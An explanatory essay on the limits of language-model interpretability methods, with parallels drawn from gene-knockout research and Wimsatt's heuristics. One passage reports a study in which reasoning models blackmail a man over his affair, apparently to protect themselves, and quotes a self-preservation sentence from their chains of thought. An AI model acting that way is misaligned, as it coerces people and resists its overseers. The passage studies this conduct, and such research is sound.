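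Transcoders also rely on a form of interface determinism, because training rewards them for matching each MLP block's output, not for computing it in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned a different function. In one case, separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated steps, which made the graph much easier to read but hid this reinforcement. If the original model does work this way, the simpler graph misdescribes it.

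### Bringing attention into the graph

Four months later, a team that included several of the same researchers widened the boundary. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain a head's attention by breaking down its attention score, the number from which the model calculates the weight. The model obtains the score by multiplying a vector computed at the current token, called the query, with one computed at the earlier token, called the key. If each is approximately a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs, with one feature from each position:

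attention score ≈ sum over all pairs of (query feature × key feature × strength of their interaction)

With about 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of tokens. The researchers rank the feature pairs by size and inspect the largest. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph to find which heads to explain.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the researchers found that the heads carrying "Sally" forward look both for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. They then weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the keys of these heads only, altering between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts instead. When the researchers froze the attention of all the other heads, altering fewer than half as many heads had the same effect.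 They suggest that other heads otherwise compensate for the altered ones. A researcher who always froze the rest of the model would therefore overestimate how much depends on a few heads.

They also made progress on the multiple-choice question. The relevant heads attend to an option that carries "correct answer" features, and the researchers could change the model's answer by moving these features to another option. Error nodes still obscured how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

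Enlarging the boundary created new limitations. The number of possible routes through attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. To keep the calculation manageable, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoder with a sparse autoencoder at every layer, but they could then no longer use simple arithmetic for effects that pass through MLP blocks. Those effects may now hold only near the particular prompt. The method also explains a head's score for each token better than it explains the final weights, which depend on competition between tokens. To learn why a head ignored a token, the researchers still have to inspect the scores by hand.

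Some researchers make attention easier to trace by changing the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that most attention connections have no effect. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the influence on the output, compared with more than forty in the original model. On average, accounting for 90% of the influence took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens. However, these results describe the retrained model, and the original may do the same task differently.

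A team at Fudan University instead replaces both the attention layers and the MLP blocks with more interpretable parts. *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, which presents this work on Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, reports that users can now build such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) widens the view in another way, with a tool for examining how an attention head behaves across a large body of text and not just one prompt.

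Frozen attention is still in use. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that handles images and text, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies it to language models. The latter paper states that the effects it calculates do not include a feature's influence on attention patterns. This use of the method is reasonable as long as the conclusions do not depend on why the model attended where it did.

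### One pass or many sampled chains

Even a complete graph would cover only one forward pass, which produces a single token. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they normally sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to many different chains. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers cannot understand such a model from a single chain and should study the distribution of chains it might have written.

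An analysis of only the final pass can miss influences that act through the text the model wrote earlier. Suppose a model answers "B" in 20% of its chains, but in 50% if the prompt includes a misleading hint. If a chain ends with the sentence "So the answer must be B", the model will then almost certainly answer "B" with or without the hint. The analysis could correctly find that the hint has hardly any direct effect at that point, although the hint raised the overall rate by 30 percentage points by changing the earlier text.

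Macar and colleagues found an effect of this kind in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They selected 40 multiple-choice problems on which a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", made the hinted wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each problem, they took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the chain, and had the model finish it 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they kept more sentences. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it.

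They also studied a scenario in which reasoning models threaten to expose a man's affair, apparently to protect themselves. For each of four models, they collected 20 chains that led to blackmail, and for every sentence in them generated 100 new continuations from that point. They first measured how much the outcome changed when the model wrote something different in place of a sentence. All kinds of sentences appeared about equally important. But a model can repeat a deleted idea a few lines later, so they also checked the rest of the chain and repeated the comparison using only continuations in which the idea never returned. Sentences that formed a plan now stood out as more important. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had almost no effect. The outcomes with and without them differed by 0.001 to 0.003 on a scale where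 zero means identical.

The experiment shows that these sentences did little to cause the blackmail, but the models may still have had an internal tendency towards self-preservation that influenced the plan without appearing in any sentence. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that researchers should by default study the sequence of internal states and not the written chain. Wang treats this as a working hypothesis that may not hold for every task. If it is right, resampling the text widens the boundary in time but still leaves much of the reasoning outside it.

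Looking only at the final answer also hides differences between chains. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Schönlieb and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) tracked the probabilities sixteen models assigned to each possible answer as they reasoned through problems from four benchmarks. Chains with the same final answer and similar uncertainty along the way could still differ substantially in how the models explored and revised their options.

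Running extra prompts takes little compute, but resampling takes a lot. Sampling 100 continuations for each sentence in a 60-sentence chain produces 6,000 continuations, and doing this for 20 chains produces 120,000 for one model in one scenario. The compute required gives researchers a strong reason to keep the boundary narrow, as one would expect from Wimsatt's argument. A single pass is also enough for many questions. For example, there is no chain to resample when explaining how a model predicts "Sally" as the next token after "Aunt".

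### Finished weights and the training behind them

Attribution graphs and resampled chains both take the trained weights as given, and there is a good argument for this. Once training ends, its history can affect a model's output only through the weights. Someone who knew the weights, the prompt and any random draws would need no further information to work out how the model computed its answer. This separation of training from computation is cleaner than the one Muller defended, since differences in survival among flies could still distort his colleagues' maps.

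Researchers do need training data or earlier versions of the model to answer other questions about the same behaviour, such as why the model acquired this mechanism and not another that works equally well, or whether it would keep the mechanism if training continued. The syntactic circuit in Pythia-1b relied on different attention heads early and late in training, and further training of GPT-2 reduced a set of more than forty heads to five. In either case, a correct description of the finished model would not have let a researcher predict the other version.

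Wimsatt's corollary about structure and function applies here too. To say what a trait is for, a biologist might ask what advantage explains its presence. For a head in a network, the nearest counterpart is to ask what training rewarded. A review on Neuronpedia by researchers from several laboratories compares language models with organisms because nobody deliberately programs their mechanisms. But a developer can save copies of a model throughout training and examine them later, whereas biologists usually have only fossils and living relatives from which to reconstruct an organism's past. Outside researchers can examine the copies only if the developer releases them.

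### Stating the narrower question

Wimsatt accepts a narrowed question as long as researchers recognise the narrowing. For an attribution graph, this means they can say that certain features led to "Sally" given where the model attended, but they can't say without qualification that those features explain the answer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduces the method as a way to "trace the thoughts" of a language model, without acknowledging the boundary, then acknowledges it by saying that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output.

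He also recommends drawing the boundary far enough out to include all the relevant parts of the key mechanisms, and expecting it to differ from one aspect of a system's behaviour to another. Freezing attention does little harm when explaining why a model says that Jordan plays basketball, but it can remove the whole explanation of why a model says "Aunt Sally". Researchers can state exactly what they have frozen. It is harder to state what error nodes leave out, because researchers can measure how much influence passes through them without knowing what it represents.

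## Inferring what a part does from what fails without it

A common way to learn what a part of a system does is to remove it and see what goes wrong. Wimsatt lists two errors that this method invites. Researchers may take a part's function to be whatever the system fails to do without it (item 14). A mechanic who noticed only that an engine sputters without a spark plug might conclude that spark plugs are "sputter suppressors". Researchers may also overlook damage caused by the experiment itself (item 16). Neurophysiologists first noticed this problem, but it occurs in other fields too. For example, ecologists who mark animals to count them may lower the animals' chances of survival.

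Wimsatt draws on a 1962 paper by Richard Gregory to explain why the first inference is weak. The failure an experimenter notices may be the most obvious one rather than the most important. The part may matter more to a function that is well buffered against disturbance, or to one the experimenter never tested. Even a part that does perform the function usually needs other parts to do so.

Suppose a system has two parts, A and B. Its output is 10 when both are present, 10 when either one is missing, and 0 when both are missing. Removing either part alone changes nothing, so someone who removed one part at a time would conclude that neither does anything, although the output depends entirely on them. Now suppose the output is 10 with both parts and 0 when either is missing, as with a lamp that needs both a bulb and a current. Removing either one lowers the output by 10, so the parts seem to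 contribute 20 to an output of 10. The effects of single removals add up to the total output only if the parts contribute independently, which is what the group-selection modellers assumed about genes.

In the first system, both parts may run all the time, each able to do the whole job, or A may do all the work while B starts only when A is missing. In the second case, A produces the entire output of the intact system, but removing it makes A look useless because B takes over.

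### Knockouts that look normal

Geneticists have known for decades that organisms can compensate for a missing gene. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, trace the first report of this after a gene knockout to work on yeast in 1969. The issue became pressing when geneticists compared knockouts with knockdowns, which temporarily reduce a gene's product without changing the gene. In zebrafish, knockdowns often caused severe defects while knockouts of the same gene caused none.

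A cell makes a protein by copying a gene into messenger RNA (mRNA) and building the protein from that copy. The usual knockdown reagent in zebrafish is a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that binds to an mRNA and can stop the cell from making protein from it. If a morpholino harms an embryo but knocking out the same gene does not, the morpholino may be doing unrelated damage (item 16). Or the knockout may have triggered compensation, in which case it would be a mistake to conclude from the healthy mutant that the gene does nothing.

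Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, tried to separate these explanations for *egfl7*, a gene active in the lining of blood vessels. They made a mutation that cuts the protein short and probably destroys its function. Fewer than 5% of the mutants had brain haemorrhages, and the rest looked normal and grew into fertile adults. Embryos injected with a morpholino against the same gene had severe blood vessel defects.

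The researchers then crossed fish that each carried one mutant copy of *egfl7* and injected the morpholino into the offspring. About a quarter of these had two normal copies, half had one, and a quarter had none (full mutants). If the morpholino worked only by blocking *egfl7*, it should do little to full mutants, which already lacked the protein, but if it was toxic, it should harm them as much as the others. If genotype made no difference, the 32 injected embryos with damaged vessels should have included about 8 with two normal copies, 16 with one and 8 with none. The actual counts were 17, 12 and 3. At half the dose, only one of the 42 damaged embryos was a full mutant, while eight of ten normal-looking embryos were. The morpholino therefore did most of its harm through *egfl7*, at least at these doses. At two or four times the original dose, it switched on p53, a gene whose activity often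 signals damage unrelated to the target gene.

A second kind of knockdown, which interferes with copying the gene into mRNA, also damaged the vessels. So the mutants seemed to have something that the knockdown embryos lacked. Rossi and colleagues measured more than 6,000 proteins and found one, Emilin3a, that differed clearly between mutants and normal embryos. It shares a functional region with the missing protein and was more than five times as abundant in the mutants, but it did not rise significantly in the morpholino embryos. The researchers then injected mRNA for either of two Emilin proteins along with the morpholino, and a significant proportion of the embryos escaped the circulatory defects.

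The rescue showed that the protein could replace the missing one, so its raised level in healthy mutants is less likely to be a coincidence. Rossi and colleagues conclude that the emilins are at least partly responsible for the mutants' good health, and expect other genes to be involved.

### How the mutation provokes compensation

*Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* (El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2019) reports that cells can compensate for a mutation in response to the breakdown of the mutant mRNA, rather than to a shortage of the protein. The study examined mutations in six zebrafish genes and four mouse genes, and each mutation raised the activity of at least one related gene. When the researchers injected four of the zebrafish mutants with normal mRNA for the missing protein, the related genes stayed just as active.

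Cells destroy many faulty mRNAs, including those with a premature stop signal. El-Brolosy and colleagues disabled a gene needed for this process in three of the zebrafish mutants. The faulty mRNA then decayed less, and the compensation disappeared. They also injected normal embryos with RNA that lacked its protective cap and so decayed quickly, which raised the activity of related genes. RNA altered to resist decay did not have this effect.

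If decaying mRNA triggers compensation, a mutant that makes no mRNA from the gene should not compensate. The researchers therefore deleted entire genes or the DNA that starts their transcription. Most of these mutants did not increase expression of the related genes, and several had defects that the earlier mutants lacked. Fish missing the entire *egfl7* gene had pronounced vascular defects and increased expression of the emilin genes less than the earlier mutants had.

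Many knockouts disable a gene by inserting an early stop signal, which can itself trigger the response that hides the gene's function. This is a version of item 16 in which the side effect makes the organism look healthier. The error is systematic, as Wimsatt's account of heuristics would predict, because a geneticist who relies on such knockouts will tend to underestimate what a gene does whenever the genome contains a similar gene that can replace it.

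Knockdowns do not always avoid the problem. Xie, Jakutis and colleagues (*Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events*, 2025) used an enzyme to cut the mRNA of the gene *Actg1* in mouse cells, leaving the gene intact. A related gene, *Actg2*, became more active within 14 hours, before the *Actg1* protein visibly declined. Morpholinos that only block the reading of an mRNA may avoid this effect, but reagents that destroy the mRNA may trigger it. The mechanism is still disputed. Ma and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the protein Upf3a binds to the intact faulty mRNA and helps activate related genes, in which case mRNA decay would not be the trigger.

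Compensation does not explain every healthy mutant. *Chondroitin/dermatan sulfate glycosyltransferase genes are essential for craniofacial development* describes zebrafish mutants for the gene *chsy1* that were viable and fertile, although earlier researchers had reported severe defects after morpholino knockdown. Six genes from the same pathway, including *chsy1*, were about as active in the mutants as in normal larvae. Morpholino damage unrelated to *chsy1* may be the better explanation, and a review, *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, says that such damage often is. Without a test like the one on *egfl7*, researchers cannot tell which result is misleading when a knockout and a knockdown disagree.

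### Self-repair in language models

Ablating attention heads can have similarly little effect. Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, the heads that copy "Mary" into the answer. The model's preference for "Mary" fell by only about 5%, though they had expected it to collapse. Other heads that had contributed little before then wrote the name into the prediction. Wang and colleagues called these Backup Name Mover Heads and added them to the circuit.

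McGrath and colleagues (2023) called the same phenomenon on a larger scale the "Hydra effect", after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. When they ablated whole attention layers in a language model that was recalling facts, a later layer often partly compensated. The effect also appeared in models trained without dropout, so it was not caused by that training method, which switches off random parts of a network and might be expected to teach it to cope without them.

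One can measure this self-repair by comparing two effects of the same ablation. The direct effect is the change in the output when everything else keeps its original activation. The total effect is the change when all later components recompute their activations. Suppose a head adds 3 units to the logit difference. If ablating it lowers the final difference by only 1 unit, later components have made up the other 2, so

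self-repair = direct effect − total effect = 3 − 1 = 2

A researcher who looked only at the total effect would estimate the head's contribution to the intact model's answer at a third of its actual size. Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair across several families of models on ordinary text. It was incomplete, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes overshot the original effect. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction to the total effect.

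Self-repair can occur without the network detecting a fault. In the circuit for indirect objects, some heads lower the score of the right answer. If such a head responds to a name whose score earlier heads have raised, ablating those earlier heads causes the head to lower the score less. This partly offsets the ablation and looks like compensation. McDougall and colleagues (2023) traced part of the self-repair in GPT-2 small to a head of this kind.

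Interpretability researchers can control for compensation better than zebrafish geneticists can. An embryo responds to a mutation as it develops, by making more of certain proteins, and geneticists cannot hold the rest of its cells exactly as they were. A trained network has fixed weights, and any compensation takes place within a single forward pass. Researchers can therefore freeze every other component and measure the direct effect, as Kamath and colleagues did when they froze the remaining heads in the "Aunt Sally" prompt. The direct effect shows what the head contributes to the intact model's output. The total effect is also useful because it shows how much the model would lose without the head.

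### What to put in place of the missing part

A geneticist can delete a gene, but an interpretability researcher who ablates a component has to put something in its place, and may measure the damage done by the replacement. This is the closest counterpart in language models to the toxic effects of a morpholino.

Suppose a component's output always lies between 48 and 52, and a later component subtracts 50 from it, leaving a value between −2 and 2. If the researcher sets the first output to zero, the later component gets −50, a value that never occurred in training. The model may then fail badly, although the first component carried very little information. Replacing the output with its average, 50, avoids this problem, but an average can also be abnormal. If a component outputs 5 for singular subjects and −5 for plural ones, its average over an equal mixture is 0, which it never outputs in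 the intact model. Using the component's output from another prompt guarantees a value that it does produce, but that value may conflict with the other activations, which come from the original prompt.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, list two further choices. Optimal ablation uses the constant that least harms the model's predictions, so the remaining harm is less likely to come from an unlucky choice of value. Another method adds random noise to the model's representation of the prompt.

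The choice of replacement can change which components enter a circuit, as well as how much damage removing them seems to do. For indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues took their averages from sentences with three unrelated names. Li and Subramani compared each prompt with one in which the two names had changed places, so one name still occurred twice. A component that registers only that some name has occurred before would count as part of the circuit under the first comparison, which removes that information, but not under the second, which preserves it. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they test different things, and a reader told only about "the circuit for indirect objects" can't tell which was used.

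The choice of replacement value sometimes matters little. Li and Subramani took circuits they had already found and ablated them with both zeros and averages. The resulting accuracy losses had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks. For circuits made of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the method used to find them. These results support their measurements of damage, but do not show that a different replacement would have led them to the same circuits. The study *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* had found faithfulness scores much more sensitive to such details.

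### Circuits that damage every task

Li and Subramani mainly asked whether a task's circuit is specific to that task. If ablating the "addition circuit" ruins a model's addition but also ruins everything else the model can do, the conclusion that those components do addition is as poor as the one about spark plugs.

Li and Subramani used six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions. They tested five models from three families, each with between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters. For each task, they scored every component on each of 1,000 prompts with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both methods estimate the effect of swapping a component's activation between a prompt and an altered version of it, without running a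 separate patching experiment for every component.

The top 10% of components on a prompt made up that prompt's circuit, and the components in at least half of a task's prompt circuits made up the task's circuit. The researchers did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the components (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with individual neurons inside the MLP blocks (about 229,000 to 350,000 per model). They then set each task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts from every task.

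Their measure of specificity is

specificity gap = loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit − average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits

If ablating the addition circuit lowered a model's addition score by 60 points, and ablating the other circuits lowered it by 55 points on average, the gap would be 5 points. The averages over models and tasks are below, with reuse given as a median.

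| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers (reuse) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, average ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

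Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent from prompt to prompt, but ablating a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task hardly more than ablating another task's circuit did. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they covered only about 4% of what the scoring method picked out on a typical prompt. Neither kind gives a description that is both consistent across a task's prompts and specific to the task.

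The lack of specificity is fairly easy to explain, since EAP-IG circuits consisted largely of MLP blocks, which most tasks need. In Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, the addition circuit consisted of about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Ablating this circuit leaves very little of the model's MLP computation intact, so other tasks should be expected to suffer. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. These shared components appear to be general-purpose, though Li and Subramani did not analyse the MLP blocks.

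They also tested whether the components in one task's circuit but not in another's were specific to that task. Ablating those for addition removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on their own task, or more. So at this level they found a task-specific part for only one of the six tasks.

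The two scoring methods also found different circuits for the same task. Their sets of heads and MLP blocks had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 would mean identical circuits. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The composition of a circuit thus depended more on the scoring method than on the task, which is a reason not to treat a single method's output as the model's mechanism. Much of the 0.56 is probably due to EAP-IG's tendency to select MLP blocks, since circuits that contain nearly all of a small set must overlap.

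In indirect object identification, a circuit shared across prompts can omit the features that determine the answer. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. Ablating the 256 features shared by at least half the prompts left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features instead lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides the probability by more than 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary from prompt to prompt. Someone who had ablated only the shared features might have wrongly concluded that features play no part in the task.

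These results come from models of at most 4 billion parameters and from tasks with short answers. Li and Subramani acknowledge that larger models may have the capacity for circuits that are both stable and specific. They also suggest that shared components may not be a defect, because a model that reuses the same components for many tasks may generalise better. The shared components would then be worth studying, but under a name that does not tie them to addition.

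### Controls, partial removal and rescue

Several precautions help against items 14 and 16. A matched random control helps to separate the loss of particular parts from the general effect of damage. Li and Subramani drew a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of components of each type, and calculated

necessity = (accuracy after ablating the control − accuracy after ablating the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

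If a model gets 100% right when intact, 80% after the control is ablated and 20% after the circuit is ablated, the circuit's necessity is 0.6. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, necessity averaged 0.56 with EAP-IG but only 0.11 with RelP. So ablating the RelP circuits reduced accuracy only a little more than ablating random components of the same kinds.

Such a control needs enough components outside the circuit to match those inside it. If 24 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 MLP blocks are in the addition circuit, only two are left for the control. Using attention heads for the rest would probably make the control do less damage than a true match, and the necessity score would be too high. Injecting a morpholino into fish that already lack its target is a cleaner control, because any harm the injection adds must come from something else.

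Partial removal is another precaution. Rossi and colleagues learned more from half a dose of morpholino than from a full one. A researcher can likewise scale an activation down by a tenth at a time and stop before the model's values fall far outside their normal range. However, partially removing one part does not reveal redundancy. Suppose A and B each supply 10 units, and the output is their sum, capped at 10. Halving A leaves a total of 15 units, so the output is still 10.

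EAP-IG avoids this problem by moving the whole prompt in small steps from the altered version to the original, so that A and B change together. Suppose both rise from 0 to 10. During the first half of the path, their sum is below 10, and each extra unit from A adds one unit to the output. During the second half, an extra unit adds nothing. The average effect of a unit is therefore 0.5, so A and B each receive a credit of 10 × 0.5 = 5. Together these credits equal the output of 10, whereas single ablations gave no credit to either part. Li and Subramani used only five steps, so the result is approximate.

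Removing several parts at once also exposes redundancy, and it is far easier in a network than in an animal. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and a researcher could ablate every pair. But there are more than two Name Movers and backups, so ablating a pair can't remove them all, and larger combinations soon become too numerous to test.

Even a well-controlled ablation is evidence only that the system needs a part under the conditions of the test. To say what the part does, researchers need another kind of observation. Rossi and colleagues injected Emilin mRNA into embryos in which they had suppressed Egfl7, and more of the embryos then escaped the circulatory defects. Wang and colleagues checked what the Name Mover Heads would write, and Yao and colleagues copied their agreement circuit's activations from one sentence into another. Claims that a head copies names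 or that a circuit carries grammatical number rest mainly on tests like these.

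## Giving each part one function in every context

Even a careful experiment shows only one thing that a part does. Researchers who look no further may assume that this is the part's only function and that no other part contributes to it (item 15 on Wimsatt's list). Wimsatt's example of the first mistake is haemoglobin. Biologists knew that it carries oxygen, so they had little reason to look for a second function, and only recently found a region that seems to help transport a form of nitric oxide. The second mistake is easy to make when the other parts are present in every experiment. A geneticist who disables one gene at a time leaves all the others in place, and may forget that the function needed them too.

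Three other heuristics have similar effects. Researchers may sort a system's functions into categories that do not fit the system (item 18). They may require every explanation to end at one kind of thing, such as the gene (item 4). They may combine findings about parts studied under different conditions as if the conditions made no difference (item 13).

### Four amplifiers

An example from electronics shows when it is safe to ignore the conditions. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, considers amplifiers, each of which multiplies a signal by a fixed number, its gain. Suppose we connect four of them in series, with gains of 2, 3, 4 and 5. The total gain is

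2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120

in whatever order we connect them. We can also treat the first two as a single amplifier with a gain of 6, or add a fifth amplifier and multiply again. Someone who had measured each amplifier separately could predict the total without seeing the circuit, as long as it was a series circuit.

Now suppose we put the amplifiers in two parallel branches, with two in series in each branch, and add the outputs of the branches. The total gain is

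(2 × 3) + (4 × 5) = 26

If we exchange the amplifiers with gains of 3 and 4, the total becomes (2 × 4) + (3 × 5) = 23. Exchanging two amplifiers within a branch or exchanging whole branches still makes no difference, but other exchanges do. An amplifier's importance also depends on its position. Raising the gain of 3 to 4 adds 2 to the total in the first arrangement and 5 in the second.

Wimsatt calls a property of a system aggregative if it passes four tests. It must stay the same when we rearrange the parts or swap them for similar ones, keep the same character when we add or remove parts, and not depend on how we group the parts. The parts must also not help or hinder one another in producing it. Mass passes all four tests however we divide the object, but very few other properties do. The total gain of several amplifiers passes only if they are connected in series, a condition that is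 easy to overlook because people normally connect them that way.

It also passes only for ideal amplifiers. Suppose one amplifier has a gain of 10 but cannot produce an output above 50, and another has a gain of 2 and no limit. If a signal of 10 goes through the limited amplifier first, it comes out at 50, and the second amplifier doubles it to 100. In the opposite order, the signal rises to 20 and then only to 50. The order therefore matters even in series. Measuring the limited amplifier only with weak signals would not have revealed this.

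Adding up such measurements without checking for limits would be an example of item 13. Wimsatt credits Jeffrey Schank with first noticing this error, and Schank suggested checking for it with computer simulation. Wimsatt adds that ecologists risk the same error when they combine studies of single species to explain a whole community. Goodnight's flour beetles illustrate this risk because the response in population size required both selected species.

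Researchers have a strong incentive to assume that parts act independently. Wimsatt reproduces a table, adapted from Lewontin, showing how many equations a geneticist needs to predict evolution in a population. For ten genes with two alleles each, the number is 524,799 without simplifying assumptions. It falls to 1,023 if gametes (eggs and sperm) unite at random, and to 10 if alleles of different genes also occur together only as often as expected by chance. If the genes' effects are also purely additive, one equation is enough for each gene. Researchers tend to regard a division into parts that simplifies the mathematics this much as the natural one. Wimsatt warns that such a division may be right for a different question from the one being asked.

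### One gene, one enzyme

George Beadle and Edward Tatum at Stanford made the most famous attempt to give each gene a single function. Enzymes are proteins that each speed up a particular chemical reaction, and Beadle and Tatum wanted to know how genes control these reactions. They chose the red bread mould *Neurospora crassa*, which can grow on a "minimal medium" of a few known ingredients because it makes almost everything else it needs.

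Norman Horowitz recalls the method in *Fifty Years Ago*. He learned it when Beadle came to Caltech in 1941 to recruit assistants. Beadle and Tatum exposed the mould to X-rays and grew its descendants on a "complete medium", whose yeast extract supplied many of the substances that the mould normally makes. They then moved a sample of each strain to the minimal medium. A strain that grew only on the complete medium had probably lost the ability to make some nutrient, and they could identify which by adding nutrients to the minimal medium.

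Beadle and Tatum's 1941 paper described three such mutants, which needed pyridoxine (vitamin B6), thiamine (vitamin B1) and p-aminobenzoic acid respectively. They showed that the first had a defect in a single gene, and later work showed the same for the other two. As more mutants were found, most needed just one nutrient and had lost just one step in making it. In 1945 Beadle proposed that each gene determines one enzyme.

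Work on the mould had already shown that a mutation's effect can depend on context. Chemists at the Merck Research Laboratory asked for the first mutant, number 299, to use in measuring pyridoxine. They found that it grew without any pyridoxine if they raised the pH of the medium from the usual 5 to 6. A geneticist who had tested only the standard medium would have concluded that the mutation destroyed the ability to make pyridoxine under all conditions.

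Some mutants needed two nutrients. One could grow only when given both isoleucine and valine, two amino acids with similar structures. If we classify a gene's functions by the nutrients it provides, the gene mutated here has two. Beadle's colleagues suggested that the mould makes both amino acids from a common precursor or with a common enzyme, in which case the gene has one function and the classification by nutrients was wrong (item 18). They found no such ready explanation for another mutant that needed two nutrients.

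### Delbrück's objection

In 1946 the physicist turned biologist Max Delbrück pointed out that Beadle and Tatum's method might be unable to find genes with more than one function. The complete medium can rescue a mutant only if it contains the missing substance and the substance can enter the cell. Some products, such as nucleic acids, are too large to enter, so no medium can make up for their loss. If most of a cell's functions are indispensable in this sense, a mutation that damages two functions would almost certainly damage at least one indispensable one, and the mutant would die before anyone could study it. Nearly all the surviving mutants would have lost only one function, whether or not most genes have just one.

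Delbrück's objection is strong only if indispensable functions are common. Suppose that, of 1,000 mutations, half damage one function and half damage two. If 90% of functions are indispensable, 50 of the first 500 mutants survive on the complete medium, because one in ten has lost a replaceable function. Only 5 of the other 500 survive, because both lost functions have to be replaceable. The researchers see 55 mutants, 9% of which have lost two functions, and conclude that nearly every gene has one function. If only 40% of functions are indispensable, 300 and 180 mutants survive, so 37.5% of the mutants they see have lost two functions.

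Horowitz and the Swiss geneticist Urs Leupold tested this in 1951, using mutants with a defect that appeared at only one of two temperatures. Horowitz recalls that the Merck finding about acidity led Beadle's laboratory to check whether temperature might matter too. The group began to incubate strains at 35°C as well as the usual 25°C, and soon found mutants of this kind.

Researchers can keep such a mutant alive without the complete medium by growing it at the lower temperature, where the gene still works. This lets them collect mutants affected in indispensable functions as well as replaceable ones. They then raise the temperature and see whether the complete medium rescues each mutant. In the imaginary example with 90% of functions indispensable, it would fail to rescue 945 of the 1,000 mutants. When Horowitz and Leupold ran this test on *Neurospora* and the bacterium *Escherichia coli*,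 the medium failed to rescue less than half of the mutants in each species.

This counts heavily against the claim that the great majority of functions are indispensable. A mutation that damages two functions is harder to rescue than a mutation that damages one, so the share of mutants that the medium fails to rescue is at least as large as the share of indispensable functions. Therefore, if mutants with two lost functions were common among the genes sampled, the original method would have detected many of them. This does not show that every gene has only one function.

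The sample may also have been unrepresentative. K. C. Atwood and F. Mukai obtained a much higher estimate of indispensable functions in *Neurospora* using moulds with two kinds of nuclei, so that one kind could supply what the other lacked. They explained the difference by supposing that some genes never produce temperature-sensitive mutants. Horowitz, in *Irreparable mutants in Neurospora*, acknowledged that the discrepancy was large. If the genes that the temperature method misses are mostly those with indispensable functions, the 1951 test has a weaker form of the bias it was meant to measure.

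### What became of the hypothesis

Beadle remembered that after the 1951 meeting at Cold Spring Harbor, whose proceedings contained the test, he could count the remaining supporters of the one gene, one enzyme hypothesis on one hand. Later work replaced it with a similar hypothesis. From 1957, Vernon Ingram showed that the mutation responsible for sickle-cell disease alters only one of the two kinds of protein chain in haemoglobin, so biologists began to speak of one gene for each chain. After 1977 they learned that a cell can make several proteins from one gene by cutting and joining its RNA copy in different ways.

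The converse assumption, that each enzyme depends on one gene, also has exceptions. Bacteria make large amounts of some enzymes only when a suitable substance, called an inducer, is present. Tatum's student Joshua Lederberg noted that without the inducer they usually still make about 0.1 to 1.0% as much, and that mutations can alter this low level. So a mutation that changes how much of an enzyme a cell contains need not lie in the gene that determines the enzyme's structure.

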